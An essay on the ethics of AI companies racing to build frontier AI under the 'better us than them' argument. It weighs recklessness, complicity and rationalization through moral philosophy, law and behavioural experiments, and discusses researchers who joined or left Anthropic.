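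The atomic scientists did face one danger of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the whole world, no matter whose bomb it was. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. For him, at least, "better us than them" did not justify taking that risk, which the Allies' good intentions could not reduce.

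The physicists' calculations convinced them that an atomic explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but Ord objects that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that people who badly wanted the bomb were checking their own work. In 1954, after much longer preparation, scientists from the same laboratory predicted a yield of five megatons for a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it did, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

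## Whether risking other people's lives can be courageous

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year, and people living on nearby atolls in the Marshall Islands. Nobody had asked them about the test. When we praise a soldier's courage, we usually mean that he put himself in danger, but the physicists were mostly endangering other people. A company that builds AI that might kill everyone endangers far more.

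Building powerful AI isn't brave just because the people who run AI companies would die too. If the "better us than them" argument is sound, somebody will build it regardless and the careful company would do it more safely, so its founders would lower everyone's risk of death by building, including their own. They also become extremely rich. A soldier who charges a machine gun raises his own risk of death to lower other people's, but founders don't have to make that trade, so building would be closer to good sense than to courage. Founders can still be brave in facing blame, the loss of money and friends, or the thought that they may have made a mistake nobody can undo.

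### Commanders, captains and surgeons

We sometimes call people brave for decisions that endanger others. A commander who orders a risky attack may show courage even from a desk miles behind the line, because he will have to answer for the deaths. But a government appointed him, military law limits what he may order, and a court martial can try him if he wastes lives. His soldiers enlisted, or a legislature conscripted them. He has much less licence to risk civilians' lives.

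A ship's passengers chose to board, and the captain is on the ship with them. Even so, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea tells countries to require captains to help people in danger at sea only so far as they can without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers. A captain who took five hundred unsuspecting passengers into a hurricane to save another crew might be brave, but he would still have wronged them.

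Surgeons take some of the greatest risks with other people's lives, and they are permitted to mainly because the patient has heard the odds and agreed. If the patient is unconscious, a surgeon can assume that he would have agreed, but only when the operation is for the patient's own benefit, and only until he wakes up.

Investors in an AI company accept the risks of owning its shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors could avoid the financial risk by not buying shares, but they would still face the risk to humanity, as would the billions of people who will never read the prospectus.

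Defenders of the companies can reply that governments know about the danger and let the work continue. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), says the Trump administration has been keen on winning the race with China. That gives an American company some public backing, though permitting the work is much weaker support than commissioning it. Most of the people at risk also live in other countries and did not vote for that administration.

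Some risks can be imposed on people without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and we accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads and the same rules bind everybody. The difficulty with AI is the size of the risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Stanciuc reports. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1% a year for each person. Traffic kills roughly 40,000 Americans a year, or about one in 8,500, so the risk Hubinger describes is more than eighty times as large. That risk comes from the whole industry, but a company responsible for a twentieth of it would still impose about four times as much risk on each American as all the country's traffic does.

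In an emergency, a person with no authority may properly risk other people's lives. If a bus driver faints on a mountain road, a passenger may grab the wheel without asking the others. Some AI founders may see themselves as that passenger, but he has only seconds to act, and he stops at the first safe place. Anthropic has had five years, long enough to raise billions of dollars and go public, so it has also had time to seek public authority for what it does. It has gone some way towards this by asking for compulsory testing of its own models, which a company that only wanted control would be unlikely to do.

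### Reckless without being rash

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a public statement against Anthropic. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), condemned the company's "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI". "Reckless" and "rash" mean much the same in ordinary speech, but recklessness in law is a different fault from the rashness Aristotle described.

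Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a pattern for state criminal laws, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding it must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in that situation, given the purpose of the defendant's conduct and what the defendant knew. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but did not is negligent.

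Rashness is too much confidence in the face of danger, so it involves a mistake, but a person can be reckless without making one. Suppose a driver speeds through a village because he thinks he is too skilful to hit anyone. He is rash, and if he truly never noticed the danger, a court might find him only negligent. A second driver knows that at this speed he will kill somebody on one trip in fifty, and he speeds anyway to be home for a football match. He is reckless, and worse than the first driver, even though he has judged the danger correctly.

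A company that warns frankly about AI shows that it sees the danger clearly. This helps to answer a charge of rashness, but it also supports a charge of recklessness, which requires taking a risk consciously. A developer that took frontier AI for ordinary software might be merely negligent. Anthropic can't plead ignorance after printing the warning in its prospectus, and nobody would call a 10% chance of extinction insubstantial, so the dispute is about whether the risk is justifiable. This definition of recklessness is useful here as a considered standard for blaming people who take risks, whether or not a court would ever try an AI company on these grounds.

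The code's drafters thought that even a very large risk could be justified. Their 1955 comment, reproduced in Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if he "reasonably thinks the patient has no other, safer chance". On the "better us than them" argument, building frontier AI is likewise very dangerous, but the world has no safer chance. The surgeon's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere, however, so overconfidence matters here too. A company might judge the danger correctly but greatly overrate its own safety advantage, or never look hard for another way, like a surgeon who did not check whether a drug would have worked.

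Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, set a stricter condition. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that hurrying to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thinks there are better ones. In his view, the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace, and a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed to prevent a global race. The surgeon's defence might succeed if no such agreement is within reach, but otherwise it fails, however skilled the surgeon is.

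The drafters admitted that they could not say what makes a risk unjustifiable without begging the question, so they left the decision to a jury. A defendant can explain why he thought the risk was worth taking, but the jury decides whether it was. No comparable body has heard the case for building frontier AI, and so far each company has mostly decided for itself whether the risk is justified.

### George takes the job, or doesn't

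If a surgeon declines to operate, a disease harms the patient, but if a company declines to build frontier AI, any catastrophe will be the doing of the people who build it instead. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams explored whether this kind of difference matters morally through the example of George, an unemployed chemist with small children. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get George a job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, but George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man also has reservations, but he points out that the research will continue regardless. He says that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

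The example comes from Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against*, his 1973 debate with Smart. Utilitarianism judges acts by how much good they produce overall. On that view, George should take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later.

Williams doubted that this could be right, for two reasons that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguishes. The first is that utilitarians accept what he called negative responsibility, which makes us as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. George then has to answer for his keener rival's work, even though the rival makes his own choices. The second concerns integrity. Opposing these weapons is one of the things George lives by, and utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia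 of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, in much of his work he tried to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values in this way.

George's situation closely resembles the one AI companies describe, including the less scrupulous rival. But apart from his salary, the only benefit of hiring George is that he would work with less zeal. A company that builds AI faster than almost anyone else can't claim that benefit, so it has to show that its care makes up for its speed. Williams also stipulates that George's refusal wouldn't stop the research, but a real George would have only the word of the older chemist, who has an interest in filling the post.

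Integrity can also be a reason to take part. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe might feel that staying away from the companies that build it would betray their principles.

Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who finds an army officer about to have twenty prisoners shot. The officer offers to free the others if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, was probably right, though not obviously so. Enough lives can outweigh a person's reluctance to do harm himself, and AI companies believe that far more than nineteen are at stake. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, the prisoner he shoots would have died anyway, and the prisoners are begging him to accept. An AI company is relying on a forecast rather than an offer like the officer's, and hardly anyone has begged it to go ahead.

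### Beans and dirty hands

Another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", including the claim that one's own part in a harm is too small to matter. He imagined a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. Their consciences trouble them, so when they return the next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers are just as hungry as the first time. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts, as a fraction of the harm that everyone does together.

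The point applies to anyone who works on a small piece of a large AI model. Nolan reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. Suppose, hypothetically, that the company raises the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. Among about eight billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths, or about 16,000 for each employee. If the company instead lowers the chance by a point, each employee's share is about 16,000 lives saved. Equal shares are crude, because a receptionist and a head of research contribute very different amounts and the company could replace either. But no employee can settle the matter by saying that their part is tiny.

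The bean example is less help against George's adviser, whose excuse is that a keener man will take the job. If that is true, George's refusal on its own saves nobody. Glover judged acts largely by their results, so he could not simply dismiss this excuse, and he considered the wider effects of refusing, including its influence on other people. Coxon's resignation did influence other people. Huamani reports that two people still employed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Benton (2026), who had left the company two weeks earlier and meant to explain why at some point, credits Coxon in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* with making him want to do it that week.

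"Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), by the American political theorist Michael Walzer, is about people who do wrong for a good reason. In his best-known example, a newly elected leader learns that bombs will go off in apartment buildings within a day, and orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where they are. Walzer thought the leader should give the order even though it is wrong. A good leader feels guilty afterwards because he is guilty, and he doesn't argue himself out of it by counting the lives he saved. Walzer wanted punishment as well as private remorse. He preferred the example of the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill a grand duke and accept execution for it, and he regretted that there is nobody to punish politicians in a similar way.

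The "better us than them" argument may be most honest when framed as a case of dirty hands. A company that framed it this way would admit that exposing people to this risk without asking wrongs them, even if every alternative is worse, and would accept that it owes them something. But Walzer's leader was elected and earns nothing from the torture, while the owners of an AI company earn a great deal from imposing the risk they would have to be sorry for. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

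Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, asks whether payment on that scale changes the morality of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He isn't sure, but he insists that anyone who takes the job also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances.

This is a good account of what people with dirty hands still owe. After the torture, Walzer's leader ought to try to end the war that led to it. Similarly, an AI company ought to try to make it possible for everyone, including itself, to stop racing. Soares asks a company to do everything in its power, which no company will ever manage, so his standard doesn't distinguish a company that tries fairly hard from one that barely tries. It would be more practical to compare how much money and political influence a company uses to change the race with how much it uses to win.

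### Keeping one's hands clean

People who refuse to take part can also be criticized. George keeps his conscience clear, but his children suffer and the weapons arrive sooner. His critics can say he cares more about his own purity than about the people the weapons will kill, a fault philosophers call moral self-indulgence. Glover discussed a remark in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture that a simple brave man takes no part in lies, which may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. If lies will rule the world either way, it is hard to see whom his refusal helps.

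Williams answered the charge in his 1976 essay "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence". He accepted that the vice exists. A self-indulgent giver thinks about his own generosity instead of what someone else needs. But a man who refuses to work on nerve gas may be thinking about nerve gas, not himself. Williams added that integrity is not a motive. People show it by acting on what they care about most, and they needn't think about integrity to do so.

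People who refuse may therefore not have the bad motive they are accused of, but they could still be wrong, since someone can refuse for excellent reasons and leave the world worse off. The same charge can also apply to people who say yes. A founder who enjoys thinking of himself as tough enough to bear the burden of saving the world is as preoccupied with himself as anyone who takes pleasure in his own innocence.

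### Joining with open eyes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, began working full-time at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team there that studied how dangerous AI might be. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the decision and made most of the case against it. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. The most promising one he knows depends on good luck, or on AI systems finding the solution themselves.

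He does not underrate the danger, so a critic would have to accuse him of recklessness. He believes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk, and that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else otherwise will. He adds in a footnote that this reasoning has a bad form, held by people who want to be part of the action and say that others will build it anyway.

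He tentatively judges that Anthropic does more good than harm. It can study dangerous models, share what it finds and press for regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the field without Anthropic, though he adds that one should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does such things even when they would cripple its business.

Carlsmith also argues that taking a job at a harmful company can be right. In a long footnote, he starts with the usual objection that a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. He replies that one person's work can push the other way, but that still leaves open whether taking part is permissible. He does not try to settle this, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger,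 are right to be there. This is weak support because people's intuitions about colleagues they admire tend to be generous, and he says himself that his conclusion follows only if the intuition is reliable.

Another footnote discusses an argument from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Some decision theorists hold that if the other prisoner reasons exactly as you do, you should keep quiet, because you should choose as though you were choosing for both. Applied to AI, this suggests that Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every racer to follow, and stop. Carlsmith answers that some racers intend to keep going whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't mirror Anthropic's, so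 Anthropic would not be choosing for them if it stopped.

He is right that this blocks the simple argument, but it leaves out the racers who do think alike. Suppose that five companies are racing and that three of them reason as Anthropic does. Choosing for all three means comparing a race among all five with a race between the two least careful. If those two are a month behind, stopping would let them win, but if they are three years behind, it would give safety researchers and governments up to three years to act. The footnote therefore can't settle the matter without facts about who the determined racers are and how far behind they are.

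Was it brave of Carlsmith to join Anthropic? He lost some standing among people whose opinion he valued. One reader commented that his post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that his reasoning was convoluted. Another thought he had just weighed the same objections differently. He also took precautions to make sure he could leave. He secured the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and he planned to keep his finances comfortable even if he resigned or the shares fell. He hoped that if he came to think joining had been a mistake, he would admit it and leave, but he did not promise to.

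Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked what conditions would make that right, which is the question he most needed to answer. In the post, he says that finding he could no longer write as he wanted would be a strong reason for him to leave, but he doesn't describe a discovery about a model or a decision by the company that would also be a strong reason. Someone less candid than Carlsmith could join in the same way out of cowardice, because everybody he respected was joining and he dreaded being left out, and never have to notice that this was his motive.

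### Leaving

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from a very large amount of data. He left the industry. He accepted that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, but thought they were locked in a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. His deeper objection was about authority. He called entering the final stretch of that race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the office chat program. One might make the same complaint against the captain in the hurricane.

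George's adviser would have told Coxon that Anthropic would replace him with someone less worried. It probably did, and by leaving he gave up any chance of influencing colleagues from inside. But his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which he could hardly have done by staying on as a pretraining researcher and working slowly. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than a hundred protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

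Joe Benton's choice was harder in one respect, because he worked on safety. When a worried safety researcher leaves, the company becomes less cautious without slowing down. Benton says his former colleagues feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. He arranged to join METR, where he could examine AI companies from outside. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while the public cannot see what is happening at its frontier, since a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside ever knowing. He wants companies to report incidents and near misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and submit to independent assessment. He also thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and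 having just left its safety team, he was well placed to judge.

Both men left to do something about the danger, and that is much of what makes leaving brave. Leaving can also be a way to stop feeling responsible. A researcher who believed his colleagues were about to do something terrible, but left quietly and kept his shares, would have protected only himself. (Rotblat left quietly too, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden him to explain.) Staying can be just as evasive when people do it mainly to avoid an awkward conversation.

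Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, stayed and publicly agreed with Coxon. In the post that gave his 10% estimate, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He may be making a mistake by staying. But a timid man in his position would not have told the people exposed to the risk how large he thought it was, as Hubinger did about ten weeks before his employer sold shares to the public.

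### Saying it plainly

Speaking out about AI danger is easier to call brave than building AI, because the speaker mostly risks himself. Soares argued for speaking out in a 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks many people who understand the danger are cowardly in what they say about it, even when they sound confident. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

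If people usually respond well to frankness, those who hold back fear something that isn't very dangerous, which is cowardice in quite a strict sense. Soares's evidence for this is suggestive but rather selective. Five of the seven national security professionals he approached about his forthcoming book praised it strongly. But most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and he was trying to sell the book. A friend who had helped write SB 1047, a California bill requiring AI companies to file safety reports, thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid to make sense. He concedes that the bill's defeat fitted both theories.

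Speaking plainly is also riskier for some people than for others. Soares's institute exists to warn about AI, so he risks little by warning. A civil servant or an engineer at a frontier company may risk their career by saying the same thing. Carlsmith raises a different reason for holding back. An industry leader's warnings carry unusual weight, and a company that raises the alarm too often may not be heard when it matters. This is a fair point about timing, but someone who never wants to raise the alarm could always use it as an excuse.

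Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express their fear in private. Soares accuses Amodei of doing something similar in September 2026, when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to insisting that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. Amodei has published long essays about the danger, so it would be unfair to say that he hides it. But Hubinger had already said plainly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

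A chief executive who says plainly on television that his product might kill everyone invites the question of why his company is still building it. Soares noticed a similar problem with SB 1047. He asked why its supporters were proposing annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die. He thinks people can often tell when a warning doesn't match the request that comes with it. The executive has the same problem if he then asks viewers to let him carry on, and the easiest way to fix the mismatch is to soften the warning.

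## Telling honest reasons from rationalization

Shaya Zarkesh quit Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon and Benton, but he did not explain why until late November. He had joined in October 2024 to help train Claude to use a computer, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Amodei set the company much the same test in November.

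Zarkesh accuses nobody of greed. He thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that AI would be safer in the hands of people who understood its risks and would bear real costs to avoid them, and he is confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world. His worry is where this belief leads. If Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and so does a compromise on safety that keeps it ahead. He was gradually disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked falling behind. In his telling, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should work on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. (He also lists safety policies that he thinks gave way to competition.)

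Much of Anthropic's reason for pushing ahead is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh fears that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to justify. Thinking worse of rivals raises a company's estimate of its safety advantage, and is much easier than increasing the actual advantage by making its own models safer.

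He noticed the same pressure in himself. He had been proud of his work, and the thought that it might have made the world worse deeply unsettled him. As he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns, that possibility became harder to dismiss. He did not realize how motivated his reasoning had been until he left.

In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation, the example it has set other companies in safety and openness, and its recent sacrifices, which include delaying its next large training run. He also thinks it did a great deal to alert people to AI's risks. But he concludes that it has significantly accelerated the race, and that its hawkish views of competitors and China have held back cooperation.

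This is one person's impression of a company with thousands of employees. Zarkesh spent the three months after he left talking to journalists and people at other AI companies and in AI safety, who were probably more critical of Anthropic than his old colleagues. Having given up his job, he also has a reason to believe he was right to leave. But the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on his being right about Anthropic, and it can operate in a company full of decent people.

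Rationalization doesn't make the "better us than them" argument a bad one. A landlord may have an excellent argument that rent control hurts tenants. But if he would have believed it whatever the evidence, his belief isn't evidence about rent control, and he will be slow to notice if the argument stops being sound. Rationalization is dangerous in an AI company for the same reason. The argument may be sound when the company adopts it, but the company will keep believing it after a premise has become false.

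### Ten euros or a mouse

Economists call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse, and several have tested whether it changes what people do. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment in which 124 people in Bonn, mostly students, each decided the fate of one healthy mouse. They could take €10, in which case the experimenters would gas the mouse, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. Beforehand, they watched a video of mice dying this way. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person in the group chose it, all eight mice died.

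Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups 58.6% did, and every group's mice died. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, which saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

The participants were right that their own choice was unlikely to matter, though believing this made them behave worse. With 41.4% of people refusing, the chance that all seven of a person's partners would refuse was about 0.2%. Falk and colleagues also ran a version about donations to a children's cancer charity and asked uninvolved people to predict what the participants would do. These predictions closely matched the participants' own beliefs, so the participants don't seem to have invented a low opinion of one another to excuse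 themselves.

If an estimate by Falk and colleagues is right, the excuse also made the outcome worse for the mice. They calculate that only 8.9% of people would take €10 to kill eight mice if the decision were theirs alone. If everyone in the groups had chosen as they would alone, each group would have had about a 47% chance of sparing its mice. A person can therefore give the replacement excuse honestly and accurately while helping to make it true.

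In another variant of the charity experiment, people chose one after another. Once they learned that someone before them had taken the money, almost nobody gave it up. AI companies are more like these people than like the groups who chose simultaneously, because they can see that their rivals are already building.

### Does it help to know that it is wrong?

A strong enough norm against reckless AI development might be a remedy if people used the excuse only where they saw little wrong with the act. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports a series of experiments on whether people use the excuse when a competitor could take a profitable deal that they turned down for ethical reasons. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they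 were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version concludes only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (Bartling, 2015), described people under a clear norm as behaving as if they looked only at their own conduct, much as George does when he turns down the chemical weapons job.

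Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) reached a less hopeful result in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. They set up markets in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each trader could make only one trade, so a trader who abstained could reduce the harm. In another the limit was three. In a third, any single trader could supply the whole market, so abstaining achieved nothing. In the one-trade market, 16% of traders tried to make trades with tiny profits, compared with 32% in the three-trade market and 83% in the unlimited one. Yet people judged such trading about equally inappropriate in all three, so those who chose to trade did so knowing it was wrong.

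Nobody has fully explained why norms held in one set of experiments and collapsed in the other. For AI the disagreement may matter less than it seems, because there is no settled norm against building frontier models. Many people admire the companies that build them, and governments court those companies. The excuse should therefore work well here, whichever result applies.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders to guess how much their fellow traders cared about the vaccines. Their earlier working paper, *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020, revised 2022), reports that people who had traded in the multi-unit markets guessed much too low. They had watched others trade greedily and concluded that the others didn't care, without allowing for how many were trading only because they thought someone else would. An AI company that sees its rivals racing could make the same mistake and conclude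 that they care little about safety, when some of them may be racing for the same reason it is. This could happen even if no company is greedy, and it could account for some of the distrust that Zarkesh describes.

Hearing that someone else will do it anyway can change a person's choice. In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) report a survey of 2,369 Germans about purchases such as travel from Munich to Paris by plane or train. The flight was cheaper but emitted far more carbon dioxide, and the researchers carried out some choices with real payments and donations. Telling people that the plane would fly anyway and that somebody else might take the seat raised the share choosing it by 5.5 percentage points. Their estimate of how many others would fly also rose, by 3.7 points. The same excuse had no significant effect on whether they bought apples from New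 Zealand or Germany.

### The motorcyclist and the driver

The participants in these experiments mostly judged the facts fairly and then used them as an excuse. Other research examines whether having something to gain changes how people see the facts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same case documents. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and stated what would be fair.

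The motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. The roles were arbitrary and the bonus rewarded honest guessing, but people still tended to interpret the case in their own side's favour. In a follow-up, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the documents and making their guesses. Only 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. People who already know their side seem to read the evidence in its favour.

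Warning participants about this bias did not help much, because they took the warning to be about their opponent. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Any AI company could do this exercise in public with little effort. Carlsmith did something like it when he explained why he was joining Anthropic, and his post is more convincing for it.

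Zarkesh fears a more specific bias, in which people think badly of others because it excuses their own behaviour. Di Tella and colleagues tested this in *Conveniently Upset* (2015), using a game in which one player could take tokens from another. Players who could take more were more likely to believe that the other player would act corruptly. But when Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber compared such players with neutral observers in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020), the players thought no worse of their opponents than the observers did. They only thought less well of them than players who had less to gain from cynicism. So the temptation seems to stop people from giving others the benefit of the doubt, without making them invent faults. In an AI company, it might make people reluctant to revise a low opinion of a rival that had improved.

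### From ten euros to a trillion dollars

These laboratory results are weak evidence of how a large company behaves. Most participants were students deciding within minutes, anonymously, for small sums. An AI company has years to think, clever staff who argue with one another, and critics who examine its statements. More thought could correct a bias, but it could also help clever people find better excuses. Zarkesh says that being surrounded by brilliant, well-meaning colleagues who shared his biases made those biases harder to recognise.

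Some of the experimental findings are also fragile. A well-known earlier experiment with mice seemed to show that trading in a market erodes people's morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, in *Does market interaction erode moral values?*, got the same main result but traced it to playing repeatedly, which wears down people's scruples with or without a market. (That would be little comfort to AI companies, which decide whether to build a more dangerous model every few months.)

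Babcock and Loewenstein describe some evidence from outside the laboratory. A survey in Pennsylvania asked the leaders of teachers' unions and school boards which nearby districts were comparable with their own. The districts that the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more on average than those the boards named. The bias persisted even though both sides deal with pay for a living and real money was at stake.

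The mouse experiment differs most from the AI case in the argument available to participants. Whoever took the money in your place would do exactly the same harm, so you could argue only that you would be replaced. A company that says "better us than them" also claims that its replacement would do *more* harm. Falk and colleagues cite Boris Johnson, who used this fuller argument in 2016, when he was Britain's foreign secretary, to oppose a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He told Parliament that if Britain stopped, other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with "nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues allow that such an argument can be sound, but suspect that it is often a mere excuse.

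They also quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped the energy company Enron hide enormous losses before its 2001 bankruptcy. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Fastow could not claim that the next finance chief would have committed a worse fraud. That claim would have made it harder to judge whether he should stay, and he could have persuaded himself much more easily that he should.

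The experiments therefore can't show that Anthropic or OpenAI is rationalizing, but they show that the replacement excuse appeals to ordinary people when €10 is at stake, and that people's judgement favours their own side even when they are paid to be accurate. It would be surprising if people with far more to gain were immune to either effect.

### When the most hopeful group decides

A careful company might be overconfident even if no one in it cared about money. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several groups each judge independently whether something would do more good than harm, and any one of them can do it alone. Each group may overestimate or underestimate the benefit. The group that acts will be the most optimistic one, which is likely to have overestimated it.

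Suppose five companies estimate the risk that a new system would cause a catastrophe. The true risk is 10%, and their estimates are 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. The average is correct, and no company is biased. Each would build the system only if it thought the risk was under 6%. Four decline, but the company that estimated 4% goes ahead, exposing the world to a 10% risk that it honestly believes is 4%.

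The danger grows with the number of companies. If each company has a 20% chance of mistaking an unacceptable project for an acceptable one and going ahead, the chance that at least one of five independent companies does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If at least three of the five had to agree first, the chance would fall to about 6%.

Greed would make this worse. If the hope of profit lowered every estimate in the example by two points, the company at 7% would fall to 5% and build as well. But the curse can occur without greed, so a company can be rash in Aristotle's sense without being self-serving, and an outsider can't infer bad motives from its overconfidence.

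The same selection affects who founds careful AI companies. Many people must have wondered whether they could build AI more safely than the existing developers. Those who thought they would be only slightly safer, or no safer, did something else. The founders are the ones who rated their own safety advantage highly, and some of them will have rated it too highly. As people with doubts leave, the group that remains also becomes more confident than the group that joined.

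Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, or decide together, for example by a vote. A group that can't consult the others can ask itself what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. A company whose four peers had all looked at the same system and declined would have good reason to doubt its own 4% estimate. An early case of the problem came in 1939, when Szilard urged other physicists not to publish their findings on chain reactions and a single group, Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway.

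AI companies are not fully independent, since they hire one another's staff and read much of the same research. This weakens the curse, because five companies that tend to make the same mistakes are less likely to include one that is wildly optimistic. It also makes pooling their opinions less effective as a remedy, because pooling won't remove an error they all share. A defender of Anthropic could rightly add that others had already started when it was founded, but the companies still face new decisions that one of them can make for everybody, such as whether to let AI run its own research.

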